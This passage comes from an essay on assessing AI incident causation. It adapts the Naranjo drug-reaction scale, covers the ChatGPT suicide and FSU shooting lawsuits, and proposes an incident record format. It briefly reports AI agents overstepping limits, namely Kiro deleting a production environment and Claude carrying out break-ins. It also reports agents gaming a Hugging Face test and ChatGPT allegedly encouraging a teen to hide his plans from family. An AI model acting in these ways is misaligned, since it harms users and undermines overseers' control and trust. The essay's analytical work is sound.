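| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Well-documented incidents of the same kind |
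| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Times in the log |
| Did the patient improve after stopping it? | +1 | 0 | Harm that ends when the company withdraws the system |
| Did the event return on restarting it? | +2 | −1 | Reruns of the same situation |
| Could other causes alone have produced the event? | −1 | +2 | Other people, software or faults at work |
| Did the event return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | A matched control without the suspected cause |
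| Did tests find the drug at toxic levels? | +1 | 0 | None |
| Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | More use or wider permissions |
| Did the patient react similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | Earlier harm to the same user or organization |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Logs and damaged files |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". These words describe the strength of the evidence. A score of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular probability that the drug caused the event.

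### How often assessors agree

Assessors can use the same questions and still disagree. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors graded 37 published cases with a newer method, the Liverpool tool. Depending on the pair, two assessors chose the same category in 57% to 97% of cases. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.43 across all seven assessors. This counts as moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

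The doctors who first published the 37 cases had used the Naranjo score and rated 78% of the reactions "probable" and 8% "definite". The Liverpool assessors rated 53% "probable" and 21% "definite". Different people used the two methods, so the difference could come from the people or the methods. Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) compared ten such methods in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* and noted that the result varies with the method, though most share common features.

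Language models already label many AI incidents, so their performance matters too. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* tests a small medical model on the Naranjo questions. The model matched human assessors more than 80% of the time on six questions, including those about placebos and toxic levels. Reports rarely cover these topics, so "unknown" was probably often an easy answer. Agreement was only 53% to 64% on timing, other causes and objective evidence. These questions matter most for AI incidents, though larger current models would probably do better on them.

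### What carries over to AI

Timing and objective evidence also apply well to AI incidents when a company keeps logs. Restarting an AI agent works better as a test than restarting a patient's treatment, because reruns don't hurt anyone. Stopping the agent is less informative, because switching it off doesn't restore a deleted database.

The main difference is that a drug is normally judged against what would have happened to the same patient without it, whereas an AI system could be judged against several alternatives. The Kiro outage would score 5 on the Naranjo questions: 2 for timing, 2 for the lack of an alternative cause (faulty permissions can't delete anything by themselves), and 1 for objective evidence. That makes Kiro a "probable" cause. The score wouldn't depend on how many engineers would have deleted the environment in Kiro's place, because an engineer who wasn't there isn't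 an alternative cause.

### Deaths after conversations with a chatbot

Cause is especially hard to judge when the harm depends on a person's own decision. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot isolated him from his family and coached him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI had removed safeguards that would have ended such conversations.

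OpenAI replied that the full chat history shows Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. Its filing also lists "misuse" among the possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

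None of OpenAI's points settles whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT, but they may also have made him easier to influence. A hundred good replies don't show that the harmful ones had no effect. Misuse and a weakness in the product could both be causes.

The family's most informative allegation is that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his relatives find out. If the transcripts support this, they contain a specific reply, sent when he may have been undecided, where a different reply might have brought help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the complaint quotes the chats selectively. The company filed the transcripts under seal, though the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

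OpenAI could answer part of the question by restarting the recorded conversations with stronger safeguards and counting how often the replies changed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) anticipates the argument that design-defect law doesn't fit language models, because nobody can trace an output to specific programming. Reruns would partly answer that argument by showing what a differently designed model would have written, but they couldn't show what Adam Raine would have done after reading it.

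The Naranjo score doesn't help much either. The case gets 2 points for timing and 1 for objective evidence. It then loses 1 point if other causes could have led to the death, for a total of 2 ("possible"), or gains 2 if they couldn't, for a total of 5 ("probable"). Since the question is only whether other causes *could* have been enough, nearly every suicide would be rated "possible", whatever the chatbot wrote.

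California courts use a different test for negligence, which is whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes. ChatGPT wouldn't have to be the only cause. But conduct usually fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it, so the court still needs a view on what would have happened without ChatGPT, even though that is unknown.

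### A killing by a user

In a second lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

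Those arguments mainly concern fault and liability. ChatGPT's replies could have made a difference to the gunman's decision even if OpenAI had no way to foresee it. A court's refusal to dismiss the case wouldn't establish cause either, because courts generally assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

### The base-rate problem

Some people will die after using a chatbot even if it has no effect on them. Lawyers for several families cite OpenAI's figure of 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 63,000 of those users would die by suicide each year, or about 1,200 a week.

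Many of those people would also have discussed suicide with the chatbot. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations that suggest suicidal planning or intent. Distress leads people to have such conversations, so a conversation before a death is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed.

By the same numbers, even a 1% change in risk due to the chatbot would add or prevent about 630 deaths a year. As with crash rates, a good estimate of the overall effect still wouldn't identify the people harmed, so the text of a conversation is better evidence about a particular death than any overall rate.

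### How the lawsuits stand

No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. The Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026) joined the Raine case with 11 others in February and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that lawyers filed four more private suits in October and expect them to join the same proceeding.

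Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that week. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, which may be easier to prove than the cause of any one death.

The explanation in the OECD's incident database entry *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) describes ChatGPT's use as "directly linked" to multiple suicides, although the article it summarizes is about lawsuits. The incident title in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6892* is more careful because it includes the word "Allegedly", but readers can't tell whether the doubt is about what ChatGPT wrote or about whether it affected the outcome.

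### Separating who acted from why

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) rate their confidence that an AI agent performed the actions separately from their confidence in the explanation of why it did. The explanation can get a high rating only if a controlled comparison or independent evidence supports it.

One study sorts its incidents into 16 entries. Confidence that an agent acted is high in 13, but confidence in the explanation is high in only one, an academic experiment on price-fixing. Confidence in the explanation is medium in seven entries and low in eight.

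The two ratings differ because investigators can tell from logs which system ran a command without being able to tell why. For example, when Anthropic revised its explanation of its models' break-ins, nobody doubted that Claude had carried them out.

Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack also explain it differently, but all attribute it to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face concluded that the agent was looking for solutions to the test, while OpenAI reported that most agents already had the right answer but thought the scorer also checked their method. METR's explanation differs from both.

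People can also lose confidence that an AI acted, as happened when the Swedish broadcaster TV4 concluded that a person had deleted its reality show. If the AI did not act, any explanation of its behavior has to be dropped too.

An incident record needs a separate place to compare the agent with a person, because even a perfect explanation of the agent's behavior wouldn't show whether a person would have done the same.

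### A record that names its comparison

The following format is a synthesis of the methods described so far, and no database is known to use it. It has six fields:

1. **Phase:** one part of the incident in which a different decision could have changed the outcome.
2. **Actor:** the person or system that acted, with a confidence of high, medium or low.
3. **Baseline:** the person, system or condition that replaces what was there.
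4. **Evidence for the baseline:** none, judgment, rate, simulation or experiment.
5. **Verdict:** whether the replacement would have changed the outcome, given separately for each baseline.
6. **Revisions:** the date of each change and the reason for it.

Dividing an incident into phases allows different verdicts on different parts, such as the collision and the dragging in the Cruise crash. It also requires deciding where the incident begins and ends, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

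For the Kiro outage, the first two fields might look like this.

| Phase | Actor | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives Kiro overly broad permissions | AWS staff | Medium, based on Amazon's account |
| The environment is deleted | Kiro | High that Kiro was involved, medium that it chose the deletion |
| The service stays down for 13 hours | Unclear | Low |

The deletion has at least four possible baselines.

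| Baseline | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro with narrower permissions | Judgment | No outage |
| Kiro choosing a safer change | Judgment | No outage, if a safer change was possible |
| An engineer working alone with the same task and permissions | None | Undetermined, but testable |
| An engineer whose plan a colleague reviews | None | Undetermined, but testable |

The revision field would read "December 2026: first version". Amazon's explanation and its critics' complaints are both consistent with this record because they rely on different rows. "Testable" corresponds to the WHO-UMC category "conditional". The verdict on what Raine would have done without ChatGPT would be closer to "unassessable".

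Suppose AWS later gave the task to 20 engineers working alone in a copy of the system, and six deleted the environment. The third row's evidence would change from "none" to "experiment". If Kiro would always have deleted the environment, the verdict would be that an engineer had a 70% chance of avoiding the outage, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. The other rows would not change, and the revision field would show when and why the verdict changed.

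### Objections to the format

Adding six fields would mean more work for editors, and those who rely on news reports might leave even more fields empty than they already do. But editors can enter "none" or "undetermined" in seconds, and either entry gives readers information that a blank field doesn't. Database operators could ask for several baselines only when the harm is serious. Using a language model to fill in the remaining fields would save time, though the Naranjo results suggest that people should check its answers about other causes.

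Companies could choose baselines that make them look good, such as Waymo's modeled driver who starts at the car's own speed. Critics can do the opposite and compare an AI with a person who never makes mistakes. A database could reduce this problem by setting a minimum list of baselines for each type of incident in advance. Companies could add baselines but not remove any, and the record would name whoever supplied the evidence. A company could still withhold unfavorable results, but the row for that baseline would be marked "none", so readers would see that evidence was missing.

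False precision is harder to prevent. A simulated driver depends on its designers' judgments, even though "simulation" sounds more scientific than "judgment". A careful judgment can also be better than a poor experiment, so the format does not rank the kinds of evidence. It has no total score, and it allows a percentage only when someone has measured or modeled the human baseline and can give a range.

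Readers might still take "undetermined" to mean that the AI was not at fault, and two editors might reach different verdicts from the same report. The Liverpool researchers had several people grade the same cases to measure how often they agreed. Anyone who wants to adopt this format should first run the same test on a few dozen AI incidents.
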